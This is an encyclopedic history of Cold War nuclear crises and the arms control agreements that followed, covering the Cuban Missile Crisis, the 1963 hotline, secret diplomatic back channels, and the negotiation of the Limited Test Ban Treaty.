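# Nuclear crises and the arms control agreements that followed them

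## Nuclear crises, arms control and the idea of a window

Between 1962 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed more than a dozen agreements on nuclear weapons, and some of the most important came soon after war between the two had seemed close. The best known example is the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which they and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Many officials and scholars have thought that the crises led to the agreements, because leaders who had come close to nuclear war were willing, until the fear wore off, to agree to things they had refused before.

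A nuclear crisis is a confrontation or false alarm in which leaders or officials see a higher risk of nuclear war. Arms control covers agreements between rivals that limit weapons, their testing or their use, without ending the rivalry. People who think crises help arms control often speak of a window, a limited period in which governments can reach an agreement that was politically impossible before.

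### Why enemies sign agreements

Around 1960, American strategists worked out the case for negotiating with an enemy. The economist Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, started from the problem of surprise attack. If each side could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each would have a reason to fire first in a crisis, and would know that the other did too. If both sides' missiles could survive an attack and still hit back, neither would gain by going first. Schelling concluded that military cooperation with an enemy could improve a country's own position, since both are safer when their retaliatory forces are secure, less prone to accidents and under less pressure to strike quickly. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article, argued in the terms of game theory that preparing for war is not zero-sum, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss.

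Schelling and Morton Halperin built on this in a 1961 book. They described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. In Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), Michael Krepon, who spent his career on nuclear risk, called theirs the most widely used definition. He also cited a less familiar one by Donald Brennan, for whom a good measure reduces existing dangers by more than the risk it adds. That added risk is mostly the risk of cheating, which critics of arms control have always emphasized. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), they argue that the United States should not give up forces or flexibility for a promise that a rival may break.

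Arms control does not require disarmament, which means getting rid of a type of weapon altogether. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cold War agreements rarely forced the United States or the Soviet Union to change its planned nuclear forces much, though the talks were often one of the few channels between the two governments.

Arms control agreements differ widely in what they require. Some cap the number of weapons or abolish a category of them. The 1991 START I treaty, for example, allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Test bans leave existing weapons in place but make new ones harder to develop, which matters most to countries that do not have any yet. Confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of missile launches, reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The hotline of June 1963,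 a direct text link between Washington and Moscow, is one such measure. The two governments set it up after messages during the Cuban crisis had taken hours to arrive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not fit neatly into any of these groups, because it restricts which countries may have nuclear weapons but does not cap the arsenals of those that already had them.

### From talks to a treaty in force

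Governments sign a treaty once negotiators have finished the text, but signing does not yet make it binding. Each government must then ratify the treaty, formally consenting to be bound through the process its constitution sets out. In the United States, the president sends the treaty to the Senate, where the Committee on Foreign Relations examines it. The committee can stop a treaty by never reporting it back. If the treaty reaches the floor, two thirds of the senators present must vote for it. The Senate may attach conditions, but any condition that changes what the treaty requires needs the other side's agreement. The president completes ratification by signing the instrument of ratification. A treaty between two countries enters into force when they exchange these instruments, and a treaty among many countries enters into force when enough of them have deposited theirs.

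Ratification can take far longer than a political mood in Washington lasts. President Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons, in 1974, but the Senate did not approve it until 1990, after the two countries had negotiated new verification provisions. Soviet ratification was seldom in doubt once the party leadership had approved a text, so American ratification was usually the uncertain step.

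Presidents have been able to avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. The hotline agreement of 20 June 1963 and the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War of 22 June 1973 were executive agreements, which bind the country in international law without a vote in Congress. Both houses of Congress approved the 1972 Interim Agreement on offensive missiles by joint resolution. A brief opening may therefore leave enough time to set up a communication link but not to conclude a treaty that cuts weapons.

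### How each side checks the other

Verification is how one country judges whether another is keeping an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* distinguishes between information from national technical means and information from on-site inspection. National technical means operate from outside the other country's territory and include satellites, radars, seismometers and equipment that intercepts signals. Governments would run most of them anyway to gather intelligence. On-site inspection involves sending people or sensors onto the other country's territory, and it happens only where a treaty provides for it.

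The method of verification shaped what the two sides could agree to limit. Satellite images could show how many missile silos existed but not how many warheads each missile carried. The agreements of the 1970s therefore counted launchers. Moscow refused inspections on its soil at the time, and treaties began to require on-site inspection only in the 1980s. The treaties also relied on the phrase "national technical means" without defining it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, thought this omission practically guaranteed misunderstanding and political friction.

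No verification method can detect every violation. The American standard has been whether the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, a judgement the Congressional Research Service calls essentially political. Two officials with the same satellite pictures can disagree about whether a treaty is safe to sign, and a change in how much risk leaders will accept can matter as much as a better sensor.

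### The Cuban Missile Crisis

In 1962 the United States had about 25,500 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300, according to Glaeser's *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba to narrow the gap and to protect the island from an American invasion. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October. President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs wanted an air strike and an invasion. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October and called a "quarantine" because a blockade implied a state of war. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, American forces later went to DEFCON 2, the second-highest level of readiness, which meant that war involving the Strategic Air Command (the force of nuclear bombers and long-range missiles) was imminent.

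The most dangerous day was 27 October. Khrushchev had offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, and now also demanded that American Jupiter missiles leave Turkey. Air defence troops in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) describes another U-2 straying into Soviet airspace the same day. American ships and aircraft also harassed the Soviet submarine B-59 as it surfaced. Its captain reportedly called for the nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, intervened. The National Security Archive (2022), which has collected the crew's recollections, notes that the men who confirmed the order had not witnessed the exchange.

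That evening Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter*, publicly offered assurances against an invasion of Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its weapons under United Nations supervision. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, secretly told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiter missiles would also leave Turkey within four or five months. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal the next morning. The president then hid the agreement on the Jupiters, even from former presidents. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* quotes him telling Harry Truman, "we rejected that".

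### Crises and agreements, 1962 to 1991

The table includes China's first nuclear test and the invasion of Czechoslovakia because both affected negotiations, although neither was strictly a nuclear crisis.

| Date | Event | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| 16–28 October 1962 | Cuban Missile Crisis | |
| 20 June 1963 | Hotline agreement | 20 June 1963 |
| 5 August 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 10 October 1963 |
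| 16 October 1964 | China's first nuclear test | |
| 1 July 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 March 1970 |
| 20–21 August 1968 | Invasion of Czechoslovakia | |
| 26 May 1972 | SALT I: Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Interim Agreement | 3 October 1972 |
| 22 June 1973 | Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War | 22 June 1973 |
| 24–25 October 1973 | US nuclear alert during the Middle East war | |
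| 3 July 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | 11 December 1990 |
| 18 June 1979 | SALT II treaty | Never |
| September–November 1983 | War scare | |
| 8 December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1 June 1988 |
| 31 July 1991 | START I treaty | 5 December 1994 |

### "After" and "because of"

The letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev are good evidence that both men saw the crisis as an opportunity. On 28 October, the day it ended, Khrushchev proposed to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons and general disarmament. In the final paragraph of his reply, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces, Kennedy agreed that disarmament needed urgent attention and suggested that the two sides might make real progress "now, as we step back from danger". He gave priority to the spread of nuclear weapons and to "the great effort for a nuclear test ban". That effort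 was already four years old, so the crisis may have changed the leaders' minds, or it may only have given them a good moment to advance an existing negotiation. The letter is consistent with both explanations.

Accounts of the period often support the link between the crisis and arms control by listing the agreements that came next. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former American intelligence official, told NTI (2022), a nuclear security organisation, that the near miss left both sides shaken and that they "lost no time", then named agreements up to 1972. The near miss in 1962 is a plausible cause of a treaty in 1963, but it explains much less about one signed by different leaders in 1972. Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, goes further and traces the beginning of arms control to the lessons of the crisis. But Schelling's essay shows that the idea was older than the crisis, and the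 practice was too, since the Antarctic Treaty, which demilitarised a continent, had been in force since 1961.

Other historians emphasize causes that existed before and after the Cuban missile crisis. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the treaties of 1963, 1968 and 1972 served the two superpowers' shared interest in preserving their weakening control over the world. Both feared a West German bomb, the spread of nuclear weapons to poorer countries and growing disobedience among their own allies. But Cameron also argues that failure in Cuba persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation had run its course, and that only then could Kennedy deal with the German question. Historians still disagree about how much each cause contributed to the test ban.

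The intervals in the table are not reliable evidence that a crisis led to an agreement. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty followed the 1973 alert by a little over eight months, a shorter gap than the one between the Cuban crisis and the 1963 treaty, but it did not enter into force for another sixteen years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came almost six years after Cuba, the most dangerous crisis of the period. With this many agreements in under thirty years, several would have come soon after a crisis by chance.

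Asking three questions about each case produces better evidence. The first is what the crisis changed. A convincing answer identifies a person or institution that accepted terms it had earlier refused, and bases the explanation on letters or minutes from the time, because memoirs tend to simplify the lesson. The second is what was already prepared. If governments had a draft text, experienced negotiators and a working method of verification before the crisis began, the crisis may have influenced the date of an agreement more than its content. The third is what ended the opening. A leader's death or fall from power, a new confrontation, opposition in the Senate or a new weapon could each end it, and each has different implications for how long the next opening might last.

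The secret bargain over the Jupiter missiles is a small test case for these questions. The historian Philip Nash, cited by the National Security Archive (2023), calls the exchange of missiles in Cuba for missiles in Turkey and Italy the first arms reduction agreement of the Cold War. The crisis changed the timetable for removing the Jupiters. Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin a timeframe of months, and the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963. But the reasons for removing them predated the crisis. The missiles were obsolete and vulnerable, submarines could take over their task, and Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that Washington meant to remove them anyway.

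The documents conflict on whether there was a deal. In the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Robert Kennedy wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could never be a deal over Turkey. On the same day, Dobrynin (1962) reported to Moscow in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* that Robert Kennedy had confirmed an "understanding". The missiles were removed on schedule, which supports Dobrynin's version. But Robert Kennedy refused to put anything in writing, and in March 1963 the State Department told its embassies to discourage comparisons between the two withdrawals. This secrecy made the exchange hard to use as a precedent, and nearly ten years passed before the two governments agreed to dismantle weapons again, in SALT I.

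## The 1963 hotline and the secret channels between Washington and Moscow

Washington and Moscow had no direct link in October 1962, so leaders tried to reach each other through embassies, news agencies, journalists and intelligence officers. Robert Kennedy could make his offer on the Jupiter missiles in a single evening because he and the Soviet ambassador lived in the same city, but letters between the two leaders took far longer. These delays strengthened the case for the hotline of June 1963. Secret contacts continued after the crisis, and by 1971 the president's adviser and the Soviet ambassador were settling questions about missiles that the official negotiators could not.

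### How long a letter took

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote the letter that first suggested a way out of the crisis. A messenger brought it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4.43 p.m. (9.43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy translated it and dated its telegram 7 p.m. (noon in Washington). According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume XI*, the first section reached the department at 6 p.m. and the last at 9 p.m. The heading on the telegram, reprinted in Khrushchev's *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), shows that the White House received it at 9.15 p.m., eleven and a half hours after the messenger delivered the letter. Translation took at most a little over two hours, and sending the long secret telegram took most of the remaining time.

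The delay made it hard to tell what Moscow's position was. The next morning, before Kennedy had answered, a second message arrived with the demand about Turkey. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also thought the first letter contradicted what Khrushchev had told U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, and asked colleagues to find out which had come first.

Broadcasts were faster. Moscow published the second message immediately, and the White House gave Kennedy's reply to the press as well as to the Soviet embassy. When Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October, Kennedy answered the broadcast before the official text had reached him (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*). The White House released his answer at 4.35 p.m., 28 minutes before the time on the telegram to Moscow. But Kennedy wanted his offer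 on the Jupiters kept secret. According to the National Security Archive, he thought NATO allies would see a public promise as a concession to blackmail, so he sent his brother to make the offer in person.

### The private envoys

A back channel is a secret line of negotiation that bypasses the official diplomats. The Kennedys had one before the crisis through Georgi Bolshakov, a military intelligence officer who edited a Soviet magazine and held a post at the Soviet embassy in Washington. Evan Thomas, in Hot Air's *We may owe our lives to a back channel with Russia* (2017), describes Bolshakov's first meeting with Robert Kennedy, on a park bench in May 1961. The two met dozens of times over the next eighteen months.

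In the summer and early autumn of 1962, Bolshakov passed on assurances that Khrushchev would not send offensive weapons to Cuba. The Kennedys later concluded that Moscow had misled them through him, and they stopped using him. On 5 November, a newspaper column described the deception. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry*, Dobrynin (1962) noted that only Robert Kennedy could have known some of the details and concluded that he was behind the column.

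Bolshakov's last contribution may have made the crisis worse. On 23 October two American journalists met him at Robert Kennedy's request, and both raised the idea of trading the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba. The historian Philip Zelikow argues in *The Dangers of Back Channels* (The American Interest, 2017) that the president had not authorised this. He thinks Bolshakov's report and a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann probably encouraged Khrushchev to demand the trade publicly on 27 October, just as a simpler settlement seemed close. Some evidence suggests the column mattered more. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior Soviet leader, told Fidel Castro that Moscow had not thought about the bases in Turkey until Lippmann raised them. But Mikoyan was also hiding the secret agreement on Turkey from Castro, so his account is weak evidence.

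The journalist John Scali and Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's station chief in Washington, became intermediaries by accident. After they had lunch on 26 October, Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had proposed a settlement: the Soviet Union would dismantle its bases under United Nations supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would pledge not to invade. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, took this for an official offer. That evening Scali told Feklisov that the government saw "real possibilities" in it.

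The KGB's files do not support Rusk's reading. Fursenko and Naftali, in *Using KGB Documents*, found that Moscow had not told Feklisov to propose anything, and that Feklisov reported that Scali had suggested the terms. Feklisov did not cable Moscow until about midnight. The cable arrived at 2.20 p.m. on 27 October, Moscow time, and spent four hours in the KGB chairman's office. By the time the Foreign Ministry received it, Khrushchev had already sent his second letter. In Washington, however, Kennedy's advisers used Scali's report to read Khrushchev's first letter, which was vague about removing the missiles, as an acceptable offer. They were wrong about Feklisov's authority, but the terms were close to those that both governments accepted two days after the lunch.

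Robert Kennedy's meeting with Dobrynin on 27 October was different because the president and a small group of advisers had agreed on the message beforehand. Zelikow does not count it as a back channel, since Dobrynin was the official ambassador. He also thinks its main point was to warn that the United States would soon attack, rather than to give the assurance on Turkey. According to Dobrynin's cable, Kennedy wanted an answer the next day but called this a request, not an ultimatum. Kennedy also said that if the United States bombed the bases, the Soviet Union would "undoubtedly" respond somewhere in Europe. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein point out that this weakened the threat, because Kennedy was admitting how much an attack would harm the United States. They think he was asking for help in avoiding a war that neither side wanted.

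It is less clear how much the meeting changed. Zelikow writes that before Dobrynin's report arrived, Khrushchev had told his colleagues he would give way, and that the report mainly made them hurry. The message also changed as people repeated it. In Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy says only that some generals and others are "itching for a fight", but in Khrushchev's memoirs, Kennedy warns that the army might overthrow the president.

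### Norman Cousins in Moscow

Norman Cousins, who edited the *Saturday Review* and campaigned against nuclear testing, carried messages after the crisis. The Vatican had asked him to see Khrushchev about better relations and the release of imprisoned clergy. Kennedy met him in November 1962. According to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that Washington wanted peaceful relations and saw a test ban as an important step towards them. In December Khrushchev talked with Cousins for more than three hours and said he would meet Kennedy "more than halfway".

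Cousins also brought back information that diplomats rarely heard. Khrushchev told him that during the crisis he had asked his military advisers whether standing firm might kill 500 million people. As Cousins recalled it, the advisers looked at Khrushchev as if he were mad. In Washington, Cousins told Rusk about his visit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* also records a Soviet complaint that the Americans had misled Moscow about how many on-site inspections they would accept under a test ban.

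That dispute was still blocking the talks in April 1963, when Cousins saw Khrushchev again. The National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation* shows that Dobrynin had discussed the trip with Robert Kennedy beforehand, so by then the official and private channels were working together. Back home, Cousins urged President Kennedy to make a new public gesture towards Moscow, and the president did so in a speech at American University in June.

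Cousins had to go back four months after his December visit to try again, so American University's *Norman Cousins JFK's Historic Peace Speech* overstates the visit's effect when it credits it with breaking the impasse. Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, calls Cousins's role important and overlooked but also says he played only a small part. Cousins could tell each leader that the other was serious, but he could not settle the number of inspections.

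### How the hotline worked

Both governments had proposed better communications before the crisis. The Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), which reprints the agreement with an official history, traces the idea to worries about surprise attack in the 1950s. In April 1962 the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" among heads of government, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal in July. Both proposals were part of draft treaties on general and complete disarmament, which had little chance of success, and Moscow would not separate its communications proposal from the rest of its programme.

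On 12 December 1962, about six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed the hotline as a measure that the two sides could adopt on its own, and Moscow accepted. The idea predated the crisis, but the crisis probably persuaded the Soviet government to stop insisting that the hotline be part of a much larger treaty.

The main text of the memorandum that the two delegates signed in Geneva on 20 June 1963 is only a few sentences long. Each government promised to keep the link running on its own territory and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The White House (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war by accident or miscalculation.

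An annex set out the technical details. The main telegraph cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup. The Soviet Union paid for the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the part from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the section in between.

Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. The two governments exchanged teleprinters, machines that send and print typed text, so that each could print the other's alphabet. A hotline in October 1962 would have saved most of the nine hours the embassy's telegram took to reach Washington, but the message would still have needed translation.

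The messages also had to stay secret while they crossed several other countries. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, the two governments used Norwegian cipher machines, so neither had to show the other its own technology. Each machine combined every character of a message with a random character from a punched tape, and the receiving machine used an identical tape to reverse the process. If the tape is truly random and the operators use it only once, nobody can break the code. Each government made the tapes for the messages it sent, and its embassy delivered the copies in the other capital.

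The hotline carried written messages and was never a telephone, although Allison and *Hotline established between Washington and Moscow* (HISTORY.com editors, 2009) both describe it as one. Secure speech was technically difficult in the 1960s, and written messages gave translators time to avoid mistakes. Service began on 30 August 1963. Crypto Museum gives 13 July, but it also reproduces a press caption according to which a Soviet teleprinter was delivered to the Pentagon on 26 August.

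The Soviet Union first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so McNamara had to order a temporary connection to the White House. The two governments exchanged twenty messages during the war. Three concerned the *Liberty*, an American ship that Israeli forces had attacked. The United States also used the hotline to explain its fleet movements in the Mediterranean. The leaders used it again during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war.

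The cable was easy to damage, and a Finnish farmer once cut it with a bulldozer. On 30 September 1971 the two governments agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet, but these did not enter service until January 1978. On 17 July 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps, charts and handwriting at 6 to 15 seconds a page. Moscow had left the main talks on nuclear missiles several months earlier, but the two governments could still agree on a better link because it limited no weapons and neither side had to trust the other to carry out hidden promises.

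### Kissinger and Dobrynin

The hotline was for emergencies. In February 1969, President Nixon opened a separate channel for continuing negotiations by telling Dobrynin to bring sensitive matters to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Kissinger and Dobrynin met privately, often at the White House, and spoke by telephone. Each reported directly to his leadership. Nixon and Kissinger kept much of this from the State Department, including Secretary of State William Rogers. Kissinger could therefore explore a compromise without first getting approval from departments that might object, and Dobrynin knew he was hearing the president's position.

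The channel had its greatest effect on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in November 1969. By the end of 1970 the two delegations were stuck because Moscow wanted a separate agreement on defences against missiles, while Washington wanted limits on offensive missiles at the same time. In January 1971 Kissinger began discussing a compromise with Dobrynin, under which the two sides would negotiate a treaty on defences and also agree on certain measures to limit offensive weapons. The governments announced the compromise on 20 May 1971, and it became the basis for the agreements of 1972.

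The official American delegation knew nothing about the bargaining. Its head, Gerard Smith, learned of the deal the day before the announcement. Earlier that month the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, had sounded him out on similar ideas, and Smith had reported them to Washington as new. Unlike the American negotiators, the Soviet leadership could compare what Americans were saying in the official talks and the secret channel.

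The secrecy also affected what was agreed. The May announcement did not say whether the offensive limits would cover missiles on submarines. Without consulting the specialists who would have to negotiate the details, Kissinger had told Dobrynin that Washington could accept either answer. When the delegation later tried to include submarines, the Soviet side resisted, and Kissinger had to return to the question in 1972. The channel probably broke the deadlock sooner than the delegations would have, but it left them an ambiguity that Smith's experts might have caught.

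### Bolshakov's assurances and the claim that talk prevents war

Washington and Moscow communicated frequently in the months before the missile crisis, and Moscow used those contacts to hide the missiles. Allison and others treat private communication between leaders as a central lesson of the crisis, but in those months Moscow used several channels to give the same false assurances. Bolshakov carried them, and Robert Kennedy recalled that Dobrynin also told him in early September that missiles would never go to Cuba. Moscow had not told Dobrynin about the missiles. In *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, the president complained that he had received such assurances "both publicly and privately".

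The Americans concealed things too. Kennedy already knew about the missiles when he met Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, on 18 October, but he did not say so. Gromyko reported the next day that an American attack on Cuba was "almost inconceivable". Their direct conversation had left Moscow more confident just as Kennedy's advisers were discussing air strikes.

Communication was more useful once both leaders wanted to end the crisis and needed terms both could accept. It also helped in 1967, when Washington explained fleet movements that Soviet forces could observe. In 1962, President Kennedy could not check Soviet assurances about missiles in Cuba by asking again. When the Soviet ambassador objected to American flights over the island, Robert Kennedy replied that without them Washington would still have believed there were no long-range missiles there, according to his *Memorandum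 for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962).

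## The Limited Test Ban Treaty and whether the Cuban Missile Crisis caused it

Negotiators began talks on a nuclear test ban in October 1958 but took almost five years to agree on a treaty, because no instrument outside the Soviet Union could reliably show whether Moscow was testing weapons underground. The treaty of August 1963 avoided this problem by leaving underground tests out. American presidents had proposed roughly this kind of ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it each time. Anyone who argues that the Cuban Missile Crisis caused the treaty therefore has to explain why Khrushchev changed his mind in the summer of 1963.

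### Fallout and the moratorium

In early 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons, the equivalent of 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how radioactive debris, or fallout, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one of them. A military study found that such a bomb could dangerously contaminate about 5,000 square miles.

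Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Protest spread around the world, and Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1952 and 1956, took up the cause. President Eisenhower worried about his country's reputation, and in May 1954 he told his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

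The Soviet Union first proposed a test ban in May 1955, as part of a plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, treat this and other proposals of the time mainly as propaganda. Serious work began in 1958. On 31 March the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. That summer Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva to study how governments could police a ban. The scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Eisenhower then offered to suspend testing for a year, and negotiations opened in Geneva on 31 October.

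None of the three countries carried out a full-scale test for nearly three years. Each government had announced its own suspension, and no agreement required it. The negotiators came close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. In February the United States had proposed to ban every test except underground explosions below a seismic magnitude of 4.75, or about 20 kilotons, which were too small to monitor adequately. Moscow accepted, provided that both sides also suspended the smaller tests while they studied how to detect them. According to Burr and Montford, the two large questions left for a summit in Paris in May were how many inspections to allow and how long the suspension of smaller tests would last. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Soviet territory, and the chance of an agreement in Paris disappeared.

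In 1961, as in 1960, a crisis set back the test ban, this time by ending the moratorium. During the confrontation over West Berlin, Khrushchev's military pressed him to resume testing, and Soviet tests began again on 1 September. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest yet. Kennedy resumed underground testing in September and atmospheric testing the following April. Kimball and Boese count 178 tests by the four nuclear powers in 1962, a record.

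### Why the number of inspections mattered

Seismometers record the waves that both earthquakes and underground explosions send through the ground. In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell a small explosion from a small earthquake. To settle a doubtful case, inspectors would have had to visit the site and look for signs of a test.

In 1960 American officials decided to ask for inspections of 20 per cent of the unidentified events in the Soviet Union, or about 20 a year, which implies about 100 such events annually. If a government hid five tests among them and inspectors chose their sites at random, 20 visits would give them roughly a two in three chance of reaching at least one test. Eight visits would give them about a one in three chance, and three visits about one in seven. Intelligence about where to look would improve these odds, but inspectors might also reach the right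 place and find nothing. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought in 1959 that an inspection had only a very small chance of success. Supporters of a treaty answered that inspections did not have to catch every violation, because a real risk of discovery would deter cheating.

The number of doubtful events was also in dispute. After underground tests in 1958, the US Air Force reported that small earthquakes in the Soviet Union were much more common than the Geneva scientists had believed. Soviet scientists rightly challenged the figures. Burr and Montford explain that the Air Force estimates were far too high, but the work was so secret that nobody discovered the error for several years. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised another difficulty. He calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground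 cavity, which in theory could make a 100-kiloton test look like one of half a kiloton. Even a 10-kiloton test would have needed a cavity of about a million cubic metres, and several American officials doubted that anyone would build one.

Better seismic data later allowed the United States to ask for fewer inspections. It lowered its minimum to 12 in 1961. By July 1962 Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme, had found that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than experts had thought, and by the end of October the American figure was eight to ten. The new data probably explain this reduction better than the Cuban crisis does, because they had led American officials to begin rethinking their position before the crisis.

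Khrushchev objected to inspections because he feared spying, and better seismometers could not remove that objection. The Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year in July 1960 but withdrew the offer in late 1961. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country. In his memoirs Khrushchev wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Inspections would therefore have put Moscow at a disadvantage even if it had never intended to cheat.

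Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water were much easier to detect from a distance than underground tests. Aircraft could collect radioactive debris, and American acoustic sensors picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost as soon as it happened. A ban limited to those three environments needed no inspectors, so the two sides would not have to agree on how many to admit.

### The offers of August to October 1962

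On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the missile crisis, the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties in Geneva. One would have banned all tests and left the number of inspections open. The other, a fallback, would have banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Buchleiter, in *Crises as Catalysts*, traces the limited proposal to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Kennedy had set up in 1961. The agency's director, William Foster, told senators in September 1962 that some arms control measures might be negotiable in the foreseeable future.

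Moscow rejected both drafts, but its position was close to the second. In November 1961 the Soviet Union had proposed a ban in the same three environments, combined with an indefinite suspension of underground tests. Khrushchev returned to the idea in a private letter to Kennedy on 28 September 1962. He wrote that he was ready to sign a three-environment treaty if all nuclear powers also stopped testing underground while negotiations on underground testing continued. He suggested a limit of five years. If the United States then resumed underground tests, the Soviet Union would consider itself free to test in the atmosphere again. He argued that a treaty that didn't address underground testing would create an illusion, because both countries would keep improving their weapons.

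Kennedy discussed the letter with two former ambassadors to Moscow the next day, and a hidden recorder taped the conversation. According to Naftali and Zelikow's transcript, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Robert Kennedy had probably mentioned a six-month suspension to Dobrynin earlier that month. Llewellyn Thompson, one of the ambassadors, guessed that Khrushchev would come down to three years but not below two and a half. The president saw little benefit in even three years without a way to check on the Soviets. He also asked why Moscow would not accept a simple atmospheric ban, and wondered whether Soviet scientists were less able than American ones to test underground.

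Kennedy answered on 8 October, six days before a U-2 photographed the missile sites in Cuba. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, he rejected the five-year suspension because he did not want to send the Senate a treaty that would lapse if talks on underground tests failed. But he thought the two sides were "within striking distance" of a ban in the other three environments. He hoped to finish it by 1 January 1963 and expected the negotiators to make progress when they met again on 12 November.

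Before the crisis, both leaders had accepted in writing that they could ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater without inspections. They disagreed about whether to suspend underground tests while they negotiated a ban on those too. In 1963 Khrushchev dropped his demand for a suspension, and Kennedy got the treaty he had offered in August 1962.

### From the crisis to the deadlock of March 1963

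Khrushchev linked Cuba to nuclear testing before the crisis was over. In his 27 October letter demanding the removal of the missiles from Turkey, he wrote that an agreement could "make it easier to reach agreement on banning nuclear weapons tests" (quoted in *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation*, 2017). On 19 December he wrote to Kennedy that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve the "far simpler question" of testing, and he accepted two or three inspections a year. In a New Year message, Khrushchev and Brezhnev wrote of the whole world's hope for energetic efforts to prevent new crises (*Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy*, 1962).

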